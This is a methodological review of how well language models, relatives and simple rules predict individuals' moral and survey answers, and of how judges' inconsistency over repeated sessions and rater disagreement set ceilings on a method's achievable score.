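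1. Does the transcript contain a passage that would make a careful reader think some option clearly more or less likely? If not, the interview failed to elicit the evidence. This accounted for 85.0% of the errors.
2. If there is such a passage, did GPT-5 cite it? If not, the error is a failure of retrieval (3.8%).
3. If GPT-5 cited it, did it miss something that only becomes clear from several answers together (4.4%), or did it draw the wrong conclusion from the right passage (6.8%)?

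The 85% includes some transcripts with relevant passages. Under the audit's rules, the auditor did not count a passage as evidence if it supported GPT-5's wrong answer. In 60% of the cases without evidence, the auditor noted related passages, usually about the person's general disposition, that did not settle the choice. It found nothing related in the other 40%.

The auditor also had the right answers, which makes it easier to see evidence in hindsight. It found evidence behind 63% of a sample of 60 correct predictions, but behind only 15% of the wrong ones. Su and colleagues therefore also ran a blind audit, in which Opus 5.5 had neither the answers nor the predictions. It read each transcript alongside the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas and recorded, for each of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma, whether the transcript contained relevant evidence and which option that evidence favoured.

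The blind audit found evidence in 52% of the combinations, most of it weak. Only nine combinations included an explicit statement by the person about the kind of situation in the dilemma. Where there was evidence, the option it favoured matched the person's actual answer 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched it 48% of the time. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate where there was evidence than where there was none (43.1% against 41.0%), but the same was true when it had no transcript (43.0% against 40.1%), so the combinations with evidence were apparently easier to predict anyway.

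A second auditor, from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, attributed even more of the errors (90.5%) to missing evidence. In its blind audit, the favoured option was right 34% of the time. Because the two auditors agree, the result is less likely to be specific to one model, though no human checked their labels.

The audits don't show how much a better interview could improve the predictions. Some people may have had no settled view that would decide a given dilemma, and they might have answered differently on another day. Su and colleagues report no retest of the dilemmas, so their figures don't show which errors came from evidence the interviewer failed to bring out and which came from variation that no interview could predict.

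The transcripts did contain information about personality. When GPT-5 had two guesses at a participant's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories in a popular personality scheme, the follow-up answers raised its success rate from 32.6% to 54.3%, but they raised accuracy on the dilemmas by only half a point. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies by which they decide, and suggest asking about past behaviour in situations with the same structure as the decisions to be predicted. Such an interview would largely be a way to collect stored cases.

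### Interviews and surveys from 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* that interviews can help a good deal with another kind of question. They recruited 1,052 US adults, who each talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life story and views on social issues. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's answers from different sources of information.

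The table shows accuracy on 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| Method | Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | none | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
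| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | demographics | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | interview and other survey answers | 75.2% |

With demographic details such as age, race and party, Opus 5.5 predicted participants' answers only about one percentage point more accurately than guessing the most common answer. With an interview, it beat that baseline by ten points, and with both, by over 13. For comparison, participants repeated their own answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time.

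To keep the answers out of the model's input, Park and colleagues left the target questions out of the survey answers that Opus 5.5 received and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated an interview question. Even so, the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being enrolled in school, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

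The fine-tuned models had a further advantage because they trained on other participants' answers to the questions they had to predict. In the example with nine judges, this would be like predicting judge 7's verdict on a situation that the other eight have already decided. That task is realistic if one panel member is missing, but it is easier than predicting a verdict on a situation that nobody has judged, so the 72.8% is more relevant to new cases. Other people's answers also helped little without detailed information about the individual, as the 62.2% for demographics shows.

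For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also had the model answer with no information about anyone. Its predictions from demographics matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the person's answers only 61% of the time. Its predictions from the interview and survey matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's answers 73% of the time. Any test of an extension method for individuals could include this comparison, which requires no further answers from the judges.

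In the economic games, by contrast, adding the interview and survey didn't improve predictions. In one of these games, the dictator game, a player decides how to divide money with somebody else. Park and colleagues put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. It was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with the interview and survey, and 0.28 when they predicted the sample's average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21, so there were individual differences to predict. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, the lowest of these methods, but the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer, so its low error doesn't show that it could tell individuals apart.

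### Why the interviews helped with survey answers but not dilemmas

With a full interview, accuracy was 69.4% in Park and colleagues' study and 40.0% in Su and colleagues' study. Nearly 19 points of this difference come from the baseline of always guessing the most common answer, which is right much more often on the survey questions than on the dilemmas. The baseline doesn't explain why the interview added ten points to it in Park and colleagues' study and nothing in Su and colleagues' study.

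Sample size is a poor explanation. With 46 participants, Su and colleagues could easily have missed a gain of two points, but their confidence interval excludes a gain anywhere near ten points.

Interview length doesn't explain much either. Park and colleagues' interviews were about twice as long, but randomly removing 80% of each transcript only lowered accuracy to 67.1%. With the remaining text, equivalent to about 24 minutes of interview, the model still scored nearly eight points above the floor.

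The studies also used different models. But Opus 5.5, which made the predictions for Park and colleagues, was also the blind auditor of Su and colleagues' transcripts, and the options it favoured were usually wrong. This isn't quite a fair test of its ability to predict, because it was instructed not to guess what most people would do. Still, the result gives no sign that GPT-5 had overlooked much useful information.

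A better explanation is how closely the information resembled the questions. Park and colleagues' interviews covered people's lives and opinions, and the General Social Survey asks about much the same things. Su and colleagues asked about fears, coping and identity, then had people choose between courses of action in situations the interview had rarely touched on. The economic games support this explanation, because the interviews did not help there even though the people, interviews and model were the same as for the survey questions. The games are only partly comparable to Su and colleagues' dilemmas, though, because the games involved real money and the dilemmas were hypothetical.

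The kidney test is consistent with this, since a small neural network given a person's past choices of the same kind predicted better than the general pattern did. But these comparisons are between studies that differ in several ways. A direct test would have the same people give an interview and decide, say, 60 dilemmas. The researcher would then predict their decisions on 30 of the dilemmas from the interview, from the other 30 decisions, and from both. Until someone runs this test, the evidence favors collecting decisions over self-descriptions for extending a person's value judgments.

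### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors often ask a relative to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. Researchers test how well relatives can do this by asking patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios and separately asking a relative to predict their answers.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who decide for a patient). The surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy. Results vary widely between studies. Among those compared in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), accuracy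 ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

Some evidence on conversations is positive. The dementia review includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with markedly higher accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), however, such discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. The conclusion about life stories in the title of *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) resembles Su and colleagues' result for interviews.

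One reason for the errors may be that surrogates' predictions partly reflect what they would want for themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. The paper suggests that some of the inaccuracy may come from differences in how much risk the two partners would accept.

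Relatives' predictions need a baseline as much as models' predictions do. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) compared surrogates' predictions with those of a simple rule derived mostly from surveys of the US public. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment only if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. It requires no information about the patient's values. In the scenarios where they could apply the rule, it was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

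When nearly all patients make the same choice, surrogates can predict it accurately without insight into the individual. In one scenario from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and their surrogates predicted the choice correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so always predicting "drug" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18.

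Predicting the most common answer was also more accurate than the surrogates in two other scenarios. It was right 90.5% of the time, against their 87%, when the alternative to the drug was a procedure to remove the clot, and 78.5% against 74% when the alternative was a clinical trial. Across all four scenarios, the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, and kappa was never above 0.18.

A single rule applied to everyone can predict a person's choices as well as their spouse can, at least in the more familiar medical scenarios, so matching a spouse's accuracy would be no great achievement for a model. A method could also predict more accurately than relatives do, because it could make better use of the person's past decisions even with less information about their life.

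The figures for relatives also can't be applied to other questions. Shalowitz and colleagues think surrogates were 78% accurate in their comparison, up from 68% in the earlier review, because the selected scenarios were easier. A researcher who wants a human benchmark should therefore have a relative or friend predict the same held-out cases as the model. None of the three tests of language models reports such a comparison.

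### When the person disagrees with the majority

A single accuracy figure may not show whether a method has learned anything about an individual. Suppose judge 7 on the legal panel agrees with the panel's majority on 80 of the 100 held-out cases. A method that always returns the majority verdict is right about judge 7 80% of the time. Another method is right on 76 of those 80 cases and on 8 of the 20 in which judge 7 dissents, so its accuracy is 84%. It is only four points more accurate, but it catches 40% of the dissents, while the first method catches none. It also predicts four dissents that did not happen. An assistant that acts for judge 7 should make few errors of either kind, so it makes sense to report both the share of dissents caught and the number of dissents wrongly predicted.

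With only 20 dissents, the 40% has a margin of error of about 21 points. Averaging over many people gives a more precise result, but it measures how well the method predicts people in general, not judge 7. The published tests have the same limitation, since the kidney test held out 20 cases per person and the interview study 25.

The best-predicted person in Su and colleagues' first group was one of the researchers. GPT-5 correctly predicted 62.8% of this person's answers when given the full transcript and 50.0% when given no information about them, a difference of about three dilemmas. An assistant with months of memory about the same person predicted only 38.8% correctly, although it had already been exposed to some of the study's materials.

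## How often judges contradict their own earlier answers

A method that predicts "refuse" for a judge who answered "allow" may still match what that judge would say a week later. Researchers can measure how often judges change their answers by asking them the same questions again. The most direct measure is retest agreement, the share of cases on which a judge gives the same verdict both times.

In studies that asked people the same moral questions more than once, people rarely contradicted themselves on easy cases but did so fairly often on contested ones. A changed answer could be noise, which a researcher should average out, or a change of mind, which an extension method should follow. The difference can determine which verdict counts as correct.

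### The same kidney patients again and again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and people could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers varied the order of the patients' details and which patient appeared on the left, to make repeated choices harder to recognise.

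Three of the six choices were designed to be easy and three to divide people. In an easy one from the second study, patient A would gain 20 years of life from the transplant, had two elderly dependants and had waited five years, while patient B would gain five years, had no dependants and had waited three. In one of the choices designed to divide people, patient A had a dependant and had waited longer, but patient B would gain twice as many years of life and could work twice as many hours afterwards. Participants picked A in that choice 53% of the time.

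The researchers measured response stability, the share of times a person chose the patient they picked more often when facing the same choice repeatedly. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. In the second study, of 52 people, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the easy choices and 85.8% to 87.9% on the contested ones. In the first study, of 19 people, stability on the easy choices was also about 99%. Only one of the choices meant to be contested in that study divided people, and stability on it was 89.7%.

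Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six choices. The general population may be even less consistent. The researchers excluded 30 of the 82 people in the second study because they answered fewer than half of the questions, and the remaining 52 were probably more careful than average.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with more complicated patient profiles, which differed in up to eight details. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks in at least three sessions, held about two days apart. Six choices again came up twice in every session. In the simplest, seven details favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. On average, participants departed from their more frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time, and least often when nearly every detail favoured the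 same patient.

### What a stability of 86% means

Response stability makes people look steadier than they are, because it measures how often they gave whichever answer they gave more frequently. Someone who answers ten repeats by coin flip will give each answer exactly five times only about a quarter of the time. On average, counting ties as five, the more frequent answer comes up 6.2 times, so a person with no view scores about 62%.

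The score for random answers also falls as the number of repeats rises, from 75% for two repeats to 66% for six and 59% for twenty. In Keswani and colleagues' study, people who completed three sessions saw each repeated choice six times, and those who completed five saw it ten times. With the same degree of randomness, a person who completed fewer sessions would therefore tend to score slightly higher.

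Retest agreement is easier to interpret than stability because random answers to a two-way choice give 50%, however many times the question is repeated. It is also lower than stability for anyone who wavers. If a person picks patient A eight times out of ten, the answers match in 29 of the 45 possible pairs, or 64%. The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report for their three contested choices imply a retest agreement of roughly 80%, so their 86% stability figure is higher than the chance of getting the same answer twice.

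### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which somebody could cause one person's death to save five others. People rated each action from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), and again six to eight days later.

About half of the ratings changed. Many changes were small, but 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Those ratings moved by 3.6 points on average, more than half the scale, so most were not slight adjustments by people near the middle. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. Counting "should", "should not" and "neither" as the possible verdicts, about 75% of verdicts stayed the same on retest.

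Just over half of the participants reversed at least one verdict, and most of those reversed only one or two. Removing a few unreliable judges from a panel would therefore not solve the problem.

Questions less artificial than these dilemmas give similar results. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that answers to two moral questionnaires were about as stable as judgments of dilemmas. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and repeated the task after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. They could also answer "about the same", which makes a match less likely than if they had only two options.

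### Comparing models of one person

Repeating questions measures how consistent people are on a few cases. Both kidney studies also measured model stability, which uses every answer in a session. The researchers train one statistical model on a person's answers from one session and another on the same person's answers from a different session. They then count how often the two models predict the same choice across many pairs of patients.

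Boerstler and colleagues did this for all 6,561 possible pairs of patients in their first study. The table shows average agreement for random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Artificial judge with one fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

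Some of the disagreement behind the 80.9% figure can come from the models rather than the people, because each model learned from only about 60 answers. Two models that learn from different small samples will disagree even if the person is perfectly consistent. In the first study, the artificial judge always gave the kidney to the patient with more dependants. If the patients had equally many, it compared their drinking, then their criminal records, then the years they would gain. It never broke this rule, yet models of its sessions agreed only 88.3% of the time. So nearly 12 of the 19 points of disagreement within a person could arise without any inconsistency, which leaves about seven.

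A person who keeps the same rule but sometimes departs from it at random would produce models that agree less than 88.3% of the time. The remaining gap could therefore arise even if people don't change how they decide from session to session, though Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence that they do. A better comparison would add an artificial judge who follows one rule but departs from it as often as the participants departed from their usual answers. If models of that judge still agreed clearly more often than models of real people, a change of rule would be the more likely explanation.

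The small gap between people's agreement with themselves (80.9%) and with strangers (75.2%) would probably be wider if every model had learned from 60 answers. The models of the same person learned from one session each, while the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers. Models usually become more accurate with more data, so the comparison favours the agreement between strangers.

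Keswani and colleagues corrected their measure of agreement for chance, much as kappa does. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12).

### Noise or a change of mind

In Boerstler and colleagues' studies, misreading a question or pressing the wrong button explains very little of the inconsistency. Such slips should also happen on easy choices, where people departed from their usual answer only about 1% of the time. In the second study, a window also asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Slips may matter more in Keswani and colleagues' study, where people departed from their usual answer at least 6% of the time on average, even when nearly everything favoured one patient.

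Most of the instability comes from close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were. Answers were less stable when the patients were closer (the correlation between distance and stability was 0.43 on the contested choices). Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern, but their measure may partly create it. Random answers lead to smaller estimated weights, which make the patients look closer together, so a careless participant can appear to find every choice difficult. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size.

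However, random variation in judgment and a small, lasting change in what a person cares about will both reverse a close call more easily than a clear one. The difficulty of a case therefore doesn't show which of them caused a judge to change an answer.

On the contested choices, people took a median of eight seconds when they gave their less usual answer and six seconds when they gave their usual one. This is evidence against haste as the main cause, but response times also can't distinguish people who were torn from people who were reconsidering.

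A trend over sessions is better evidence of real change, since random variation around a fixed view should be no greater after a week than after a day. The small decline in model agreement that Keswani and colleagues found is such a trend. *Testing Transitivity* reports a similar trend in choices between gambles, where 21 of 22 people tended to reverse their choices more often between sessions that were further apart.

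Keswani and colleagues also split their participants at the median on each measure of stability. Participants with steadier answers gradually based their decisions on fewer details and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them, while those who were unsteady on both measures kept using many details. The researchers report that the unsteady group's weights shifted more and more from session to session, but their measure is a running total of the shifts, so it would rise even if the shifts were getting smaller.

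Models also predicted these unsteady people's answers less accurately. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for unsteady people than for people who were steady on both measures. The gap was five points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because the held-out answers of unsteady people are inconsistent too.

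When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its error for the unsteady group grew with the number of questions since training. The increase was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training, but it was small. For models trained on the first session, the error rose by less than one percentage point each time the number of questions doubled. This could be because participants' views changed, or because they got tired and answered more randomly towards the end.

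Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested more directly whether people had changed their minds for reasons. They brought back 241 of their participants for a third round a week after the second. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again, whereas ratings changed for good reasons should mostly have lasted. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People can be wrong about why they changed an answer, so these self-reports are weaker evidence than the repeated changes.

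There is an even simpler test with three rounds. Suppose a person says "should" with probability p each time, independently of earlier answers. If the first two answers differ, the third is as likely to match the first as the second:

p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²

The left side is the probability of returning to the first answer, and the right side is the probability of staying with the second. The two are equal for every p, so a researcher can pool people with different tendencies. If the third answer matches the second much more than half the time, some of the changes lasted. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong do not report this comparison, but their data are public.

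### Repeats within a session

*MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020), which studies choices between gambles, describes a design that can estimate both errors and real changes in preference. People face each choice at least twice in every session. The design assumes that a person's true preference stays the same during a short session, so any reversal within a session is treated as an error. A reversal between sessions can be an error or a real change.

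Let W be the share of repeats within a session that disagree, and B the share of repeats in different sessions that disagree. If errors are independent and equally likely for both verdicts, the share of true preferences that changed between sessions is

change = (B − W) / (1 − 2W)

For example, if answers disagree 16% of the time within a session and 20% of the time between sessions, then about 6% of true preferences changed (0.04 / 0.68), and most of the disagreement between sessions would be error. Boerstler and colleagues' second study and Keswani and colleagues' study both repeated choices within sessions, so their data would allow this calculation, but neither reports within-session and between-session disagreement separately.

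If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the method will make errors look too rare and real changes too common. It also wrongly counts it as an error when a person is torn and answers one way and then the other.

The evidence so far suggests that most changes in judges' answers over a week or two come from wavering on close cases, and that a small amount of the change is lasting. These studies provide little evidence about changes over months or years, and none about judges who discussed the cases between answers.

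### Which answer to score against

If a judge's answers vary at random, the best answer to test against is the one the judge gives most often over several sessions. If the judge has changed their mind, the test should use the latest answer, and the researcher should also replace any stored verdicts the judge no longer holds.

Suppose judge 7 answers "allow" in three sessions and then "refuse" in two. The most common answer is "allow" and the latest is "refuse". The judge may have changed their mind, but the pattern could also be chance. Three "allow" and two "refuse" answers can come in ten different orders, and two of those have only one switch, so a random order would have a single switch one time in five. With ten sessions, split six to four, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

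Boerstler and colleagues suggest that a judge may also waver between two similar patients out of indifference. In that case, neither answer reflects a real preference, so the researcher can count both as correct or test whether the method predicts how often the judge gives each. But who gets the kidney still matters to the patients, so a method that will make real decisions should at least flag such cases.

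Even a clear trend may not show which answer to use. The steadier people in Keswani and colleagues' study may have relied on fewer details because they were tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or because they had worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. A researcher could also show judges both of their answers and ask which they stand by, though some may defend whichever they gave last.

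In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some answers express no view, so there is nothing to average or follow. They examined 44 cases in which a person rated the same AI response to the same message more than once, with ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a simple reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected preferences made up on the spot. They based this largely on the content of the messages, so their classification is a plausible interpretation, not a measurement of what people thought.

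Leaving out unstable people or cases can change the verdicts. In another dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of this, since somebody who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out unstable cases removes the contested ones, where a method is most likely to make mistakes.

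It is safer to keep every judge and case and have the judges decide some of the held-out cases at least three times, including a few repeats within a single session. The repeats also help estimate the ceiling and show how often two verdicts on paired cases would differ by chance. The researcher can score each method against the judges' first, most common and latest answers. If the same method scores highest against all three, the choice of answer hardly matters for that comparison. For the panel of nine judges, repeating 30 of the 100 held-out cases twice would add 540 verdicts to the original 4,500.

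## How disagreement limits the score a method can reach

A method can match judges' answers more often than the judges match their own earlier answers, though researchers often treat this retest agreement as the ceiling. If judges repeat their earlier answers only 80% of the time, a method can still score above 80%. How far above depends on how the judges' answers vary. The ceiling also changes when the target is a panel's majority or an average rating.

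### One judge who sometimes wavers

Suppose a judge chooses between two verdicts and gives their usual one with probability p each time, independently of earlier answers. Two answers match if both are the usual verdict or neither is, so retest agreement is

r = p² + (1 − p)²

A method does best by always predicting the judge's usual verdict, which is right with probability p. If p is 90%, the best method scores 90%, but retest agreement is 82%. Retest agreement is lower because either of the judge's two answers can differ from the usual verdict, while a method that predicts the usual verdict is wrong only when the judge's one answer differs from it.

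If the judge wavers equally on every case, solving for p gives the ceiling:

p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

With a retest agreement of 80%, this is 89%. Now take a judge who is certain about 60% of the cases and flips a coin on the other 40%. Retest agreement is again 80%, but so is the ceiling, because no method can predict a coin flip. All other mixtures of easy and hard cases lie between these extremes:

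r ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

The lower limit holds because p − r equals (1 − p)(2p − 1) on each case, which is never negative when p is at least one half. The upper limit holds because the square-root curve flattens as r rises, so variation between cases can only lower the average p for a given average r.

Real judges fall in between, since they waver mainly on contested cases. If a judge gives the usual verdict 99% of the time on 70 cases and 75% of the time on the other 30, retest agreement is 87% and the ceiling is 92%, close to the upper limit of 93%.

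A researcher needs four answers per case to find out which extreme is closer to the truth. With three answers and a retest agreement of 80%, one answer differs from the other two in 30% of cases at both extremes. With four, the answers split two against two in 6% of cases if the judge wavers equally on every case, and in 15% if the judge answers some cases at random and the rest consistently. One judge's 30 repeated cases are too few to show this difference, but nine judges' 270 sets of answers would contain about 16 even splits at the first extreme and 40 at the second.

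Whether more answers raise the ceiling also depends on how the judge's inconsistency is spread across cases. If the researcher scores the method against the judge's most common answer out of three, the ceiling rises from 89% to 96% for the judge who wavers equally on every case, but stays at 80% for the judge who flips a coin on some cases and is consistent on the rest.

These calculations assume that judges' views stay the same and that the answers are independent. If judges remember and repeat their first answers, the whole range is too high. If they change their minds between rounds, it is too low for a method that predicts first-round answers.

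### One verdict for nine judges

A method that gives the same verdict for all nine judges on the legal panel can't match all of them when they disagree. Its best choice on each case is the majority verdict, which matches only the judges in the majority. The table is based on the assumption that a third of the cases split each way.

| Split | Judges the majority verdict matches | Chance that a fresh panel of nine has the same majority |
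|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 to 2 | 78% | 97% |
| 5 to 4 | 56% | 63% |
| Average | 78% | 87% |

The highest score a method can reach against individual judges on this panel is 78%, though two judges picked at random give the same verdict only 69% of the time. Inoshita (2026) notes in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* that Richie and colleagues showed by simulation in 2022 that agreement between raters is not an upper limit on a model's score.

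A method that predicts each named judge separately could legitimately score above 78%, say 85%, on the same panel, because its only limit is how often the judges change their own answers. Inoshita therefore calculates separate ceilings for predicting a randomly chosen rater, the majority and the spread of answers, and labels every result with its target.

A method could in principle score 100% if the target is the majority of these same nine verdicts. But people usually want to know what judges like these would decide, and another nine might decide differently. The last column of the table assumes the wider population splits in the same proportions as the panel. When five in nine people would answer "allow", the chance that at least five of nine randomly chosen people give that answer is about 63%. Even a perfect method will therefore appear wrong on more than a third of such cases.

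Asking the same nine judges again doesn't solve this. If their usual verdicts split 5 to 4 and each judge gives their usual verdict 89% of the time, the panel's majority verdict matches its usual one only 69% of the time. Close cases add a lot of chance variation to a method's score against the majority verdict, so researchers should report them separately from clear ones.

### The average of many ratings

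When judges give ratings instead of verdicts, the target is often their average, and researchers usually measure fidelity by correlation. The observed average for each case consists of a true value, which is the average that an unlimited number of similar judges would give, and noise that depends on which judges happened to rate it. Reliability is the share of the variance in the averages that comes from the true values:

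reliability = variance of true values / variance of observed averages

A perfect method predicts the true values. Since the noise is unrelated to them, the covariance between its predictions and the observed averages equals the variance of the true values. Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives the highest possible correlation:

ceiling = √reliability

The averages of two separate panels of the same size correlate with each other only at the reliability, because both contain noise. If that correlation is 0.64, a perfect method would correlate with either panel's average at 0.80, the square root of 0.64. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives the same square-root ceiling for quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered grades that penalises large misses more than small ones. It also distinguishes this ceiling from the agreement between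 two human graders.

The ceiling rises with the number of raters, because their individual departures from the true value partly cancel out. If a single rating has reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability of k ratings = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, had people rate from 1 to 5 how safe they would feel in 494 street scenes. Each image received an average of 7.4 ratings, and the estimated reliability of a single rating was low, at 0.138.

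| Ratings per image | Reliability of the average | Ceiling on correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 7.4 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Parkinson and colleagues estimated reliability by the split-half method. They randomly divided each image's ratings into two halves, correlated the two sets of averages and used the Spearman–Brown formula to correct for the smaller number of ratings in each half. They report a ceiling of 0.737, although their split-half correlation of 0.356 gives 0.725. The difference is too small to matter here.

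Their system for predicting the ratings reached a correlation of 0.262. Another version scored 44% higher on an existing benchmark but reached only 0.250 with the new ratings. Both versions were far below the ceiling, so disagreement among the raters can't explain why the better benchmark score brought no improvement. The training data is a more likely reason, as Parkinson and colleagues also suggest, because both versions learned from just 49 images collected elsewhere.

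The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every case has the same number of ratings, but in this study the number ranged from 5 to 65. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, avoids the assumption by calculating the noise for each case from its own ratings:

variance of true values = variance of observed averages − average over cases of (variance of the case's ratings / number of its ratings)

The ceiling is again the square root of the share of variance left after subtracting the noise. Suppose the nine judges rate how appropriate giving the advice would be in each situation. If the variance of the average ratings across cases is 0.50 and the variance of the ratings within a case is typically 1.8, the noise variance is 1.8 / 9 = 0.20. That leaves 0.30 for the true values, so the ceiling is √(0.30 / 0.50), or 0.77. Cumlin recommends at least 50 cases with three or more ratings each.

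To test the formula, Cumlin split the raters of four datasets into two groups, calculated the squared ceiling from one group's ratings, and compared it with the correlation between the groups. For film ratings, where some films had 5 ratings and others hundreds, the formula gave 0.72 and the actual correlation was 0.73. The intraclass correlation, a standard measure that assumes every film has the same number of ratings, gave 0.90. A researcher who used that figure would put the ceiling at 0.95 instead of about 0.85, and would blame the method for errors that come from the ratings.

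### A typical rater and a perfect method

Researchers also compare methods with a typical rater. They correlate each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then average the results. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) reports this leave-one-rater-out figure alongside the square root of the whole panel's reliability. Wan, Lin and Kreiss collected 14,706 ratings of how strongly people associate descriptions such as "a defined jawline" with women, men and non-binary people.

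The leave-one-rater-out correlation can be far below the ceiling. With nine raters and a single-rating reliability of 0.138, one rater correlates with the average of the other eight at only about 0.28, because that rater's own noise lowers the correlation. The ceiling for predicting the average of all nine is 0.77. A method that reaches 0.50 does much better than a typical rater but is still well below the ceiling, so a claim of "human-level" performance based on the leave-one-rater-out figure gives little indication of how much the method could still improve.

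Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, show the ceiling as a band with a lower and an upper bound. They compared six neural networks with 864 people's judgments of how similar pairs of faces are. On random pairs of computer-generated faces seen from the front, the six performed about equally well. On pairs designed to make the networks disagree, some networks clearly did better than others, and the gap between the best network and the ceiling grew. A method can therefore look close to the ceiling because almost any reasonable method would do well on the held-out cases.

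### Few raters make an uncertain ceiling

When each case has only a few raters, the share who give the most common answer overstates how much people agree, just as asking a judge the same question only a few times overstates the judge's consistency. If a population is evenly divided between two answers, the ceiling for matching a randomly chosen person's answer is 50%, but the more common answer in a sample has an average share of 75% with three raters and 64% with nine. A researcher who uses these shares as the ceiling will set it too high and conclude that the method has more room to improve than it does.

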